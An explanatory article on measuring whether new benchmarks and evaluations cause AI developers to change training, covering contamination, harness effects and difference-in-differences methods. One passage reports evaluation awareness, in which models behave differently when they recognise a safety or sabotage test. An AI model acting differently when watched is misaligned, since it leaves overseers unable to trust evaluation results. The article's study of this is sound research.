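# Estimating the causal effect of new evaluations and benchmarks on how AI developers train models

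## What would it mean for a benchmark to change how AI models are trained?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and researchers use it to compare AI models. MMLU, one of the best known, has 14,042 college-level multiple-choice questions, and a model's score is the share it gets right. Such scores matter commercially. Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist, remarks in an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems that chief executives now recite their company's MMLU number to shareholders. New benchmarks appear constantly. Wang (2026), in *What Do We Expect from LLMs?*, mapped 14,767 papers from January 2022 to August 2026 that introduced or updated ways of evaluating large language models, the text-generating systems behind products such as ChatGPT.

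When scores on a new benchmark rise, developers may have changed their training to do well on it, or they may have built better models for unrelated reasons and the scores would have risen anyway. Telling these apart is a problem of causal inference, like asking whether a new school exam changed what teachers teach.

The problem also applies to safety evaluations and regulatory metrics. A safety evaluation tests whether a model behaves harmfully or has dangerous abilities. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) describes one run by the UK government's AI Security Institute, in which models do research work that gives them an opportunity for sabotage. A regulatory metric is a measured quantity that a law or official rule uses to assign duties. Under the European Union's AI Act, for instance, a general-purpose model counts by default as posing "systemic risk" once its training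 has used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and its developer must then assess the risks and report serious incidents.

### How developers train a model

Few developers describe their training as fully as the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit that released the data, code and intermediate versions of its Olmo 3 models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the stages. In pretraining, the model learned to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in about 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic PDFs and computer code. It then trained on another 100 billion tokens with a much higher share of mathematics, code and question-answering. In fine-tuning, it learned from worked examples of good answers and from pairs of better and worse ones. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempted tasks, a grader scored the attempts, and each update made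 attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely.

Throughout training, the developer saves copies of the model, called checkpoints, and has to do a lot of testing to pick which one to carry forward or release. The larger Olmo 3 model needed about 47 days for the pretraining stages and nine for the rest. Testing checkpoints used a larger share of the computing power in those nine days than during pretraining.

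### Routes from an evaluation into training

The choice of data is probably the most important way in. No developer can afford to train a full-size model on every candidate mixture, so developers train small ones and compare their benchmark scores; *Signal and Noise* (2025) describes decisions about architecture, training methods and data as all resting on such small-scale measurements. Poolside, a company that makes coding models, has automated the procedure. Poolside's *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) explains how. For each experiment the company trained about 60 small models on different blends of more than 50 groups of data, then tested them on a small set of benchmarks covering coding, mathematics, science, common sense and general knowledge. From the results it fitted, for each ability *j*, a function *f_j(x)* that predicts the benchmark score from the blend *x*. The final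 blend is the one that maximizes

Σ_j w_j f_j(x) − λ D_KL(x‖x₀)

where *w_j* is the weight the company gives to ability *j*, *x₀* is a blend that its staff designed by hand, and the last term is a penalty for straying from it. If someone adds a new benchmark to one of the five groups, *f_j* changes and so does the training data, although nobody has decided to teach to that test. Small details of testing can matter too. In two case studies, *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (2026) found that seemingly minor changes to the evaluation setup led to very different development decisions.

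Developers can also write practice tasks that resemble the benchmark's own. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call the wider family of practices "training on the test task", which means using knowledge of the kind of task a benchmark contains without using its test items. They regard it as acceptable, or at least unavoidable. Their examples include Qwen, whose developers put instruction-and-answer data into pretraining, and StableLM 2, whose developers rewrote some pretraining text to look more like question-answering. The Olmo 3 team had other models write out reasoning for mathematics and programming problems, and in a small trial, training on that data raised the score on a mathematics benchmark by about 14 points. Careful developers check that their practice tasks do not copy benchmark items. For example, *Scaling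 Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compared each of its 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 items from 12 groups of benchmarks.

Reinforcement learning needs tasks with graders, and a benchmark is already nearly that. Barber and Denain, writing for the research group Epoch AI, interviewed 18 people who build or buy "environments". These are simulated workplaces, such as a code repository or a copy of Excel, with tasks that a program can grade. The same environment can be used for training or benchmarking. An employee of one startup said demand for training was 10 to 20 times demand for benchmarks. The company Prime Intellect has offered outsiders bounties to build environments based on prominent benchmarks.

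A benchmark can change which checkpoint a developer releases without changing any training run. If the developer picks the best of several checkpoints and reports its score on the same items used to pick it, some of the apparent gain is luck, as *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) showed for mathematics models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) studied Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes, where some companies could test many versions privately and publish only the best. In the paper's simulation, testing 20 versions raised the best score by roughly 50 points.

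The least visible way a benchmark can change training is by shifting staff and computing power. One founder told Barber and Denain that the big developers go for "what's valuable and what is quantifiable", and so expected office work such as expense reports to boom. Another interviewee thought mathematics might be shrinking. This fits the idea that developers put effort into whatever can be scored, but it is one founder's impression and doesn't show that any particular benchmark was the cause.

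Finally, test items can get into the training data by accident, because developers collect data from the web, where people post benchmarks. Contamination is the presence of a benchmark's test items or answers in a model's training data. It often comes from datasets that other groups have published, and Ettinger and colleagues found complete validation or test sets inside some of these. Outsiders can seldom check for contamination because, as Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) report in *Position*, most models come with no public statistics on the overlap between training and test data. Contamination doesn't always raise scores. All of GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, had leaked into the Olmo 3 data, and the model scored better on it after the team removed the leaked copies. Those copies were apparently in a different format from the test.

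### Stating the causal question

These routes show that evaluations in general influence training, but not that any particular evaluation changed how a model was trained. Poolside would have tuned its data to some benchmarks anyway, and a new one may have replaced an old one that tested much the same abilities.

A causal claim about a benchmark has to specify whether the intervention is publication, adoption or a legal duty, because these are separate events, sometimes years apart. Publication reaches every developer at once, so there is no obviously unaffected group to compare with. Adoption, meaning a developer's use of a benchmark in its training decisions or published results, varies between developers. But developers choose whether to adopt a benchmark, and a company is more likely to adopt a test of something it was already working on. A legal duty starts on a date known in advance,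 so companies may react before it applies.

The claim also needs a unit of analysis. It could be about whether a developer bought more coding data, whether a model scored higher, or whether scores on one benchmark rose faster than scores on others. Ten models from one company share data and staff, so they count as considerably fewer than ten independent cases. The claim needs a time period too, because some changes take longer than others to have a visible effect. Poolside took its smaller model from the start of training to release in five weeks, so a new data mixture could reach users within a couple of months, whereas a reorganized research team might need a year to show results.

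Then there is the counterfactual: what would have happened had the evaluation not been introduced. Write *Y_it*(1) for an outcome at developer *i* in period *t* with the evaluation in place, and *Y_it*(0) for the same outcome without it. The effect is

Y_it(1) − Y_it(0)

and only one of the two terms ever occurs. Researchers have to estimate the missing one, commonly by difference-in-differences, which uses the change in a comparable unaffected group. Even the meaning of "without it" needs care here. With nearly 15,000 papers on evaluation in under five years, the realistic alternative to a given benchmark is often a similar benchmark from somebody else a few months later, and the effect measured against that world may be small even if benchmarks as a whole have enormous influence.

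An example of a complete question is how much publishing a bookkeeping benchmark in March raised the share of bookkeeping tasks in one developer's training data over the following twelve months, compared with what that share would have been without the benchmark.

### Three outcomes that can come apart

That question concerns development practice, such as what data developers buy, what rewards they set, and which people they assign. The other two outcomes are the model's score on the test and its behavior outside the test. To see how the three outcomes differ, suppose the bookkeeping benchmark exists and has 500 tasks, and a company's score on it rises from 40% in March to 70% in September.

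Perhaps the company bought thousands of practice tasks in the benchmark's exact format. Its training changed and its score rose, but an accountant who uses the model on a client's untidy ledger finds as many errors as before. Or perhaps nobody at the company had heard of the benchmark, and it trained a larger model. The score and the model's work on ledgers both improved, but the benchmark caused neither improvement. Or the company may have tried twenty versions of its existing model and published the best result, so only the score rose.

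Suppose a rival developer reads about the benchmark and hires accountants to write realistic training material. Its model gets better at keeping books, but its score stays flat because the grading program cannot read the way it lays out its answers. A similar failure occurred when the Olmo 3 team put special chat-formatting markers into one batch of training data. The model's GSM8K score fell from 49.43 to 0, mainly because it had begun to print the markers and the scoring software could no longer pick out its answers.

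In a safety evaluation, a model may also behave differently because it recognizes that it is probably being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* warns that behavior in evaluations could then fail to predict behavior in ordinary use. Even a perfect score on a sabotage test would be weak evidence about whether the model would commit sabotage outside the test.

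### What depends on the answer

Bommasani (2022), in *Evaluation for Change*, distinguishes two views of what an evaluation is for. On the usual view, an evaluation is a lens for understanding models, and it succeeds if it gives a true picture. Bommasani argues for a second view, in which an evaluation is a force. Its makers set a goal, other people adopt it, and the evaluation succeeds if the field changes in the way the makers wanted. A funder may be paying for either, and evaluations can be expensive. In 2022, one full run of HELM, a broad suite of language-model tests, cost almost $40,000 and also used some 20,000 hours on specialized chips. A funder who wants to change the field should care a great deal about whether developers will adopt the test, but Bommasani complains that papers introducing evaluations generally do not even mention how adoption is supposed to happen.

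If benchmarks lead developers to train for what they measure, a public test of skill at breaking into computer systems might help to produce that skill, which may worry its publisher. Keeping the test items secret is only a partial defense. In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), researchers at Apple selected web documents for their similarity to benchmark examples. The models scored practically the same whether those examples came from the test items (62.4) or from the practice items that benchmark makers release alongside them (62.3). When a government mandates an evaluation, developers can't choose whether to adopt it, so any flaw in the measure affects all of them at once. Benchmarks may also have a side effect on research. In *On Benchmarks*, the economist Eva Vivalt expects social scientists to drift toward topics where no benchmark exists and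 standards of validation are weaker.

The hopeful view is that measurement directs effort to real problems. The best example is ImageNet, an image-classification benchmark on which research groups competed through the 2010s. Hardt points out that models that did better on ImageNet also did better on other image datasets, although their accuracy figures did not carry over. Bommasani shares the hope, but in 2022 he thought evaluation was losing influence because money and computing power had far more effect on the direction of language models. Thirty prominent models had reported results on only 17.9% of HELM's scenarios. He argues for a position and does not estimate any effect, and he concedes that it is hard to say how research would have gone without the famous benchmarks.

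The other expectation is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in the 1970s that statistical regularities tend to collapse once policymakers use them for control. The popular version is that a measure stops measuring well once it becomes a target. With language models, an obvious mechanism is that developers can prepare some models for the test more than others. Hardt compares this to choosing between a weaker student who crammed for the exam and a stronger one who did not.

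Experiments by developers give some support to both. In a trial on a small model, Poolside's automated blend raised scores relative to the hand-designed blend by 41% on GSM8K and by 39% on LiveCodeBench, a programming test not used in the tuning. Scores on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, fell by 6.8%. The Apple study's results were closer to Goodhart's law. Its models with data matched to ten standard benchmarks averaged 66.5 on those ten, against 64.8 for a widely used filter, but on 39 other benchmarks they scored 44.2 against the filter's 46.3. When the researchers targeted the 39 instead, the models scored 65.0 on the original ten, about the same as the filter. Targeting up to five benchmarks brought no improvement on tests outside the target set, but each benchmark added beyond five tended to improve those results. All of these outside tests are themselves benchmarks,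 so they are a fairly weak check on how a model behaves in actual use.

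## How can the effect of a benchmark be separated from general progress?

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 small puzzle games that the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit, launched in March 2026 to test AI models. Players aren't told the rules or the goal and have to work them out by trying things. At least two people solved each game without special training. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that four leading models scored between 0.1% and 0.5% at launch. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100% on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% on the standard one.

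Most of the rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores on the standard setup came within a few months. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% in ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, and GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% by late July. In early September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported a score of 62.7% for the next model.

Any developer who saw the launch scores had a reason to train models on unfamiliar games, and some may have done so. But scores can rise a lot even if no one trains for the benchmark.

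### Other reasons for a rising score

When scores on a new benchmark rise, the most likely explanation other than the benchmark itself is that models got better at almost everything. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analyzed a July 2026 leaderboard with scores on twelve benchmarks. Models that did well on one benchmark tended to do well on the others, with an average correlation of 0.79, and a single underlying factor accounted for about three quarters of the variation that the benchmarks shared. A model's release date alone explained half of the differences in that factor. A developer's score on ARC-AGI-3 would therefore probably have risen even if the developer had never heard of the benchmark, though these figures don't show by how much.

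Testers can also raise a score without changing the model. To play, a model needs a harness, the software that shows it the screen and passes back its moves. OpenAI's engineers noticed that the official harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the record became long. They kept the reasoning and summarized the old moves instead. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that those two changes raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. The gap was larger for the next model. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% in OpenAI's adapted harness with its reasoning effort set to none, 34 points more than at maximum effort in the standard harness.

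A harness can include a lot of human problem-solving. In a variant of one game, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% on its own and 97.1% with a harness that outside researchers had built. In another game, it scored 0.0% with or without the harness. In *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, Frieder (2026) reports scoring 75.56% on a competition leaderboard with an open model that ran on a single graphics card and wasn't trained on the test games. Frieder attributes the result to many separate choices in design, inference and training. For GPT-6.2 Astra, the setup accounts for 30 of the 100 points, which leaves 70 to explain, assuming the standard harness itself didn't change.

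Developers also choose which results to announce. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gave an ARC-AGI-3 score of 99.9%, which came from the adapted harness. People then compared it with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% on the standard harness, a gain of 92 points. With both models on the standard harness, the gain was 55 points. The choice of benchmarks matters too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, describes the charts at the launch of GPT-6.2 as selected to make OpenAI's models look good. François Chollet, who designed ARC-AGI, told The Decoder that it is acceptable for companies to use different settings if they clearly report the settings and the cost.

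Contamination is a smaller worry for ARC-AGI-3 than for most benchmarks, because the ARC Prize Foundation published only 25 of the games. Another 55 are for testing commercial models through their makers' servers, which carries a small risk of leaks, and 55 are only for the competition. Earlier versions were more exposed. OpenAI told the foundation that the training data for a preview of its o3 model included 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset. Google's Gemini 3 used the benchmark's numbering of colors in its reasoning, although the testers' prompt mentioned neither the numbering nor the benchmark. The foundation concluded that ARC data was well represented in the model, and it suspects that developers, on purpose or by accident, trained on large numbers of similar puzzles. If so, this training on the test task would count as an effect of the benchmark.

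The first few points of improvement on Humanity's Last Exam, a 2025 benchmark of very hard academic questions, may come from how its makers picked the questions. They tried candidate questions on leading models and kept the ones the models got wrong. But models answer somewhat erratically, so some of the wrong answers were bad luck. Suppose, for illustration, that a model has no chance on 800 of 1,000 candidate questions and an even chance on the other 200. It misses about 900, which become the benchmark, so its score starts at zero by construction. When somebody runs the same model again, it gets about 50 of the 900 right and scores 5.6%. A rival of exactly the same ability, whose right answers fall on unrelated questions, scores 10%, because nobody picked the questions based on its mistakes. This effect, called regression to the mean, can produce the first few points but not a score of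 50%. Humanity's Last Exam warns against reading much into small changes near zero.

### Subtracting the rise that would have happened anyway

Difference-in-differences deals with general progress by measuring it on something the benchmark did not affect. The researcher takes a treated test, whose scores the benchmark's publication may have changed, and a control test, whose scores it should not have changed. The estimate is

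(treated after − treated before) − (control after − control before)

To see when this gives the right answer, write *g_T* for the rise the treated test would have had without the benchmark and *τ* for what the benchmark added. The treated test then rises by *g_T* + *τ*. The control test rises by *g_C*, its own ordinary progress, plus *s*, whatever the benchmark did to it by accident. Subtracting one from the other gives

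estimate = τ + (g_T − g_C) − s

The estimate equals the true effect *τ* if ordinary progress would have been the same on both tests (the parallel trends assumption) and there was no spillover. Starting levels drop out, so the control test can be harder than the treated one without causing bias, as long as the gap in scores would have stayed the same.

Suppose a group writes a large set of questions, publishes half of them and keeps a matched half secret. Before publication, a developer's current model scores 20% on both halves. A year later, its new model scores 60% on the public half and 50% on the secret one. Scores rose by 40 points on the public half and 30 on the secret half, so the estimated effect of publication is 10 points, not the 40 that the public half alone would suggest.

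Researchers usually get the same number from a regression, which can handle many tests and dates at once. Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2023), in *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?*, used one to study Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. Weekly posts there fell from about 60,000 to 40,000 in the six months after ChatGPT came out, but they had already been falling for years. For comparison the researchers took four sites that ChatGPT should have affected less: two for mathematics, at which ChatGPT was then poor, and a Russian and a Chinese programming site, in countries where it was officially unavailable. Their equation was

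IHS(posts_pt) = α_p + λ_t + β·Treated_pt + θ_p·t + ε_pt

where *p* is the site, *t* is the week, and IHS is a transformation that works much like a logarithm. The constant *α_p* absorbs the fact that some sites are always busier, and *λ_t* absorbs whatever happened to all of them in a given week. The term *θ_p·t* lets each site have its own steady trend, and *ε_pt* is noise. "Treated" equals one for Stack Overflow after ChatGPT's release and zero otherwise, so *β* is the difference-in-differences estimate. It came out at −0.17, or about 16% fewer posts on average, and the weekly estimates had grown to about 25% by the end of April 2023. In a study of benchmarks, *α* would stand for the difficulty of each test and *λ* for the general progress of models in each month.

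### Points or log-odds

The estimated effect of a benchmark can change sign depending on how the researcher measures a rise in scores. Suppose a treated test goes from 75% to 90% while its control goes from 50% to 70%. The treated test rose by 15 percentage points and the control by 20, so by this measure the benchmark appears to have lowered scores by 5 points.

But going from 75% to 90% means getting rid of 60% of the remaining errors, whereas going from 50% to 70% removes only 40% of them. A common way to allow for this is to use log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one:

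treated: ln(0.90/0.10) − ln(0.75/0.25) = 2.20 − 1.10 = 1.10

control: ln(0.70/0.30) − ln(0.50/0.50) = 0.85 − 0 = 0.85

The estimate is now about +0.25, and the benchmark appears to have raised scores. Both calculations are correct, but they make different assumptions about what would have happened without the benchmark. The calculation in points assumes that the treated test would have risen by 20 points, to 95%, while the one in log-odds assumes a rise of 0.85, to 87.5%. We can't tell from the data which assumption is right, because nobody observed what would have happened without the benchmark, although earlier models' scores on both tests may make one assumption more plausible.

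The easiest solution is to find a control that starts at the same score. For the two halves that both began at 20%, the estimated effect is positive on any sensible scale because 60% is more than 50%. For tests that start far apart, a researcher should report both scales and be quite suspicious of a result that appears on only one.

ARC-AGI-3 bases the score for each level a model completes on a ratio, the number of moves a good human player needed divided by the number the model needed, which is then squared. A model that takes four times as many moves as the human gets 6.25% for the level. If it halves its moves it gets 25%, a gain of about 19 points, and if it halves them again it gets 100%, a gain of 75. The foundation squared the ratio to separate near-human play from inefficient play, but squaring also makes steady improvement in the number of moves look like a sudden leap. A control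 test with ordinary right-or-wrong scoring would show no such leap, so a difference-in-differences comparison between the two would find an "effect" that came from the scoring rule.

An effect is also hard to measure when scores start near the maximum. Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, studied whether a stronger coding model, Claude Fable 5, helped programmers get more of their work accepted, measured by the share of proposed code changes that went into a project within seven days. Programmers who later used Fable 5 were already at 92.7% before its release, so even a perfect model could have added only about 7 percentage points.

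### Whether the two groups would have moved together

Researchers can't test the parallel trends assumption directly because it concerns something that didn't happen, but they can check whether the two groups moved together beforehand. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues estimated the gap between Stack Overflow and the other sites separately for each of the 100 weeks before ChatGPT's release, to verify that it had been fairly stable.

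A new benchmark has no past scores, but researchers can create them by running older models on it, if the developers still make those models available. This works best when the scores are in the middle of the range. Every model tested on ARC-AGI-3 in the spring of 2026 scored below 1%, and older models presumably would too. If all the old models score close to zero on two tests, the trends will look parallel, but researchers can't tell from them which test's scores would have risen first.

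Noise can also let a bad comparison pass a check of earlier trends. Hua studied a 19-day suspension of all access to Fable 5, which a US export-control directive imposed in June 2026. Hua compared 297 programmers who had used Fable 5 with 8,908 who stayed on the weaker Opus 4.8, and estimated that access to Fable 5 raised the acceptance rate by 1.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval −1.4 to +4.3). Hua then compared the suspension with the weeks before Fable 5 came out. Nobody had the model in either period, so the estimate should have been close to zero. It was −2.6 points, with an interval from −6.2 to +1.1. That interval includes zero, but it also includes a drift between the groups several times larger than the effect Hua was trying to measure, so the non-significant result is only weak evidence that the groups were comparable.

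### Acting early

Developers may respond to a benchmark before it is released. In January 2026, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) announced that ARC-AGI-3 would come out early that year and would use interactive games requiring exploration, planning, memory and goal discovery. A company that wanted to do well had a couple of months to collect games and train on them. If it did, its models would already have been better prepared at launch, and the "before" score would include part of the benchmark's effect.

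Suppose the developer in the hypothetical case had heard about the public questions in advance and trained its model for them, so that the model started at 28% on the public half instead of 20%. The public half would then rise by only 32 points, and the estimate would fall from 10 points to 2. The usual remedy is to use a "before" model that the developer finished before the benchmark was announced, rather than before it was released. This requires knowing when the developer first learned of the benchmark, which can be earlier than the announcement because benchmark makers often talk to AI companies privately.

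### Spillovers between related skills

Training for one test usually improves performance on others, which is probably the most serious problem with applying the method to AI models. If a company responds to a public coding benchmark by buying thousands of programming tasks, its scores will also rise on the secret coding tests used as a control. Subtracting that rise removes part of the benchmark's effect, so the estimate is too small.

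In the earlier example, the developer's score rose from 20% to 60% on the public half and from 20% to 50% on the secret half. If its new model would have scored 35% on both halves without the benchmark, then the benchmark added 25 points to the public score and 15 to the secret one. Difference-in-differences estimates only the 10-point difference between these effects, which depended on the questions being public. That estimate is useful to someone worried about contamination or memorized formats, but it leaves out the 15 points the benchmark added to both scores, which matter to someone asking whether the benchmark changed what the company trained its model to do.

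A more distant control, such as a test of legal reasoning, reduces the spillover but makes parallel trends harder to believe, since coding and law might improve at different speeds even without the benchmark. Benchmarks whose scores rise and fall together across models, as in Zhu's correlations, are good proxies for general progress, but they may do so partly because training for one improves scores on the others. Zhu's correlations also compare models on a single day, so they don't show that any two benchmarks would have risen at the same rate over time.

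Spillovers can also be negative. A developer with a fixed budget may take people or data away from the control skill, as when Poolside's automated data blend lowered a science score while raising others. Subtracting the control's change then adds its loss to the estimated gain on the treated test, which makes the estimate too large. A researcher can roughly gauge the size of these problems by using several controls, some more closely related to the treated test than others. If the estimate grows as the controls become less related, spillover is a likely cause, though differing trends could produce the same pattern.

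The Stack Overflow study had a mild version of this problem. People in Russia and China could reach ChatGPT through virtual private networks, so ChatGPT probably reduced posts on the control sites a little, and the true effect may have been larger than the estimated 16%.

### Developers that adopt at different dates

So far there has been one "before" and one "after", but in practice one developer may start using a benchmark in January and another in July. For years researchers handled this with an ordinary regression like the one above, with a constant for each developer and another for each date. In 2021 the economist Andrew Goodman-Bacon showed that such a regression calculates a weighted average of all the possible two-group comparisons in the data. Some of those comparisons use developers that have already adopted the benchmark as the control for developers that adopt it later.

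That causes errors when effects grow over time. In an example with two developers, three periods and no general progress, adoption adds 10 points in the first period and 30 in the next.

| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A (adopts in period 2) | 0 | 10 | 30 |
| Developer B (adopts in period 3) | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Between periods 1 and 2, A rises by 10 and B does not change, which correctly gives an effect of 10. Between periods 2 and 3, B adopts and rises by 10, but A rises by 20 because the effect of its earlier adoption is still growing. With A as the control, adoption appears to have lowered B's result by 10. The regression gives the two comparisons equal weight in this example and estimates an effect of zero, even though adoption helped both developers in every period after they adopted. With slightly different numbers, the estimate would be negative.

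One would expect a benchmark's effect to grow over time, because some changes in training take much longer than others to show up in a model.

Brantly Callaway and Pedro Sant'Anna, also in 2021, proposed a way to avoid the bad comparisons. Their method estimates a separate effect for each group of adopters and each date, and uses as controls only developers that have not yet adopted or never do. For developers that adopt at date *g*, the effect at a later date *t* is

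ATT(g, t) = average change from g − 1 to t among adopters at g − average change over the same dates among those still without it

ATT stands for "average treatment effect on the treated". The researcher then averages these effects using openly chosen weights, for instance based on how long ago each developer adopted the benchmark. In the example, the method estimates an effect of 10 for A in period 2. It cannot estimate an effect for period 3, because every developer has adopted the benchmark by then. If every large company adopts a popular benchmark within a few months, researchers can use this method to measure its effect only over that short period, and they will miss slower changes in training.

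### Drawing conclusions from a handful of developers

Hua could compare thousands of programmers, but perhaps ten companies train leading AI models. Ordinary standard errors rely on having many independent units, and with so few companies they are often much too small. This can happen even when a dataset has many rows. Zhu's leaderboard has 421, but many of them repeat a model at a different level of reasoning effort.

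A permutation test makes fewer demands. Suppose one of eight developers adopts a benchmark. The researcher calculates the difference-in-differences estimate for that developer, then pretends in turn that each of the other seven was the adopter and calculates it again. The p-value is

p = (number of assignments with an estimate at least as large as the real one) / (number of possible assignments)

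If the real adopter has the largest estimate of the eight, *p* is 1/8, or 0.125. This is the smallest possible p-value, however large the effect, so the study cannot reach the usual threshold of 0.05. With two adopters among the eight, there are 28 possible pairs, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/28, about 0.036.

By this standard, even the Stack Overflow result is less certain than it looks. Its 1,150 observations cover 230 weeks at only five sites, one of which was treated. If the analysis were repeated with each site in turn as the treated one, and Stack Overflow had the largest fall, the p-value would still be 0.2. The published standard errors allow for month-to-month noise, but they don't account for the possibility that Stack Overflow began to decline around then for reasons specific to that site.

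The test also assumes that, if the benchmark had no effect, each developer would have been equally likely to show the largest gain. This is doubtful when developers choose whether to adopt the benchmark. A company about to release a large new model might be more eager to adopt it, and would have improved most anyway. A small p-value would then show that the adopter was unusual, but not that the benchmark was the cause.

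Researchers can get more units by comparing benchmarks instead of developers. With one treated benchmark among 40, the p-value can be as low as 0.025. But benchmarks come in related groups, and ten coding benchmarks whose scores rise together whenever a developer improves its coding data provide far less information than ten independent benchmarks.

### What to use as the control

Most of these difficulties arise from the choice of control. The easiest controls to find are benchmarks that developers don't report, and Epoch AI has compared benchmarks that developers target with ones they do not. But a company may still use a benchmark internally when it leaves it out of its announcements, and then the control is treated too. Companies may also choose which results to announce after seeing the scores. If a company runs 20 tests and publishes the five with the largest gains, scores on the published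 tests will have risen faster than scores on the others even if it trained for none of them. Sorting the benchmarks by what the company reported for its previous model helps, because the company made that choice before anyone had seen the new scores.

Unpublished tests avoid that kind of selection and can be very close to the treated test in content, but they don't always match it. The private games in ARC-AGI-3 are deliberately harder than the public ones and use different mechanics. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games in the official harness against an official score of 7.8%, but that gap may have had nothing to do with training on the public games. A stable gap would cancel out when the change on one set is subtracted from the change on the other, but easy and hard games may also improve at different speeds. Tests also become less secret with use, since testing a commercial model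 means sending the questions to the company that made it. Randomly splitting one pool of questions into public and secret halves before release gives a much better match. Like other deliberate choices about how and when to release a benchmark, this can make the benchmark into an experiment.

Developers that ignore the benchmark are an appealing comparison group because they can be scored on the same test and are exposed to the same new research methods. But they are rarely similar to the adopters. Hua could show that the two groups of programmers looked much alike before the suspension, when the median programmer had made 34 code changes in one group and 35 in the other. A small company that ignores a benchmark may differ from OpenAI in budget, data and customers, and could well have already been improving at a different rate. It may also buy practice tasks from the adopters' suppliers or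 train on the output of the adopters' models, so that the benchmark affects it indirectly. Outsiders also can't easily verify that a developer ignored the benchmark.

A benchmark can't have influenced a model whose training ended before anyone knew of it, so older models can provide the "before" scores. Running them again later also helps check the testing itself, because if an unchanged model scores higher than it did, the cause must be the harness, the grading or luck. This would have caught the effect of OpenAI's two settings. But unchanged models don't measure general progress, because they can't show how fast new models would have improved without the benchmark. Companies also withdraw old models or quietly update them, and an old model with web access may look up answers that people have posted since.

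When the data allow it, researchers can use two controls at once. Suppose an adopter's scores rise by 10 points more on a public test than on an unpublished one. Some of that gap might arise because the public questions were easier to improve on. If developers that ignored the benchmark also improved by 4 points more on the public test, subtracting their gap leaves 6 points. This method, which economists call a triple difference, removes any advantage of the public test that all developers share and any advantage of the adopter that applies equally to both tests. It can't remove the effect of a change that affected only the adopter and only the skill on the public test, such as a decision to improve at bookkeeping made before the company heard of the bookkeeping benchmark.

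## Can a benchmark's release date serve as a natural experiment?

A developer can't train a model toward a benchmark that doesn't exist yet, so only models finished after a benchmark's release can have been exposed to it. If nothing else about models changed at that date, the release would be a natural experiment, an event outside the researcher's control that exposes some models and not others in a way close to chance. A researcher could then compare models finished before and after the release.

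Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, preregistered a comparison of models released before and after each benchmark. The paper measures how fast the price of AI has fallen for a given level of ability, and the comparison was meant to test whether contamination had distorted the ten benchmarks that linked older and newer models on one ability scale. For seven of the ten, the comparison was impossible because nearly every model in the data came out after the benchmark. Zhu instead grouped models by release year. On six of the nine benchmarks with enough data for this, models of similar overall ability scored differently depending on their release year. Contamination could explain this, but so could other differences between models from different years.

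Newer benchmarks do have models on both sides of their release dates. The difficulty there is in deciding which side a model belongs on.

### Where exposure can begin

Here is a possible timeline for the hypothetical bookkeeping benchmark, published in March. A model's data cutoff is the date when its pretraining data ends.

| Month | Event | What could influence a model |
|---|---|---|
| September | The makers write questions and try drafts on commercial models | Developers receive the drafts through their servers |
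| November | Data cutoff for Model A | Nothing public yet |
| January | The makers show the test to one company; Model A's developer starts fine-tuning | That company can buy practice tasks |
| March | The makers post a preprint and the public questions | Any developer can train for the test, and copies spread on the web |
| April | Model A comes out | Its developer can pick the checkpoint that scores best |
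| June | Data cutoff for Model B | Pretraining data can include the questions and answers |
| October | Model B comes out | All of the above |

Model A's pretraining data end four months before the benchmark's publication, so the model counts as unexposed if researchers sort by data cutoff but exposed if they sort by release date. Its pretraining can't have included the published questions, but its developer had a few weeks to fine-tune for them and to choose a checkpoint. The safest course is to leave out models like this one and include only models finished by September in the "before" group.

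Some benchmarks do seem to reach developers before their release date. Li and Flanigan (2023), in *Task Contamination*, noticed that later GPT-3 models did suspiciously well on FOMC, a financial dataset released after their training data ended. The dataset's creators had tested GPT-3 models on it before releasing it, and OpenAI may have used their inputs to update the models. Makers of private tests also sometimes share them deliberately. Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *MathArena*, complain that certain organizations have had selective access to FrontierMath, a private benchmark of research-level mathematics.

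### Why release dates are not random

People tend to build benchmarks where models are weak and interest is high. Balunovic and colleagues, who test models on new mathematics contests, tried the well-known Kangaroo contest and dropped it because models had already mastered it. Humanity's Last Exam is an extreme case, with questions chosen because leading models missed them.

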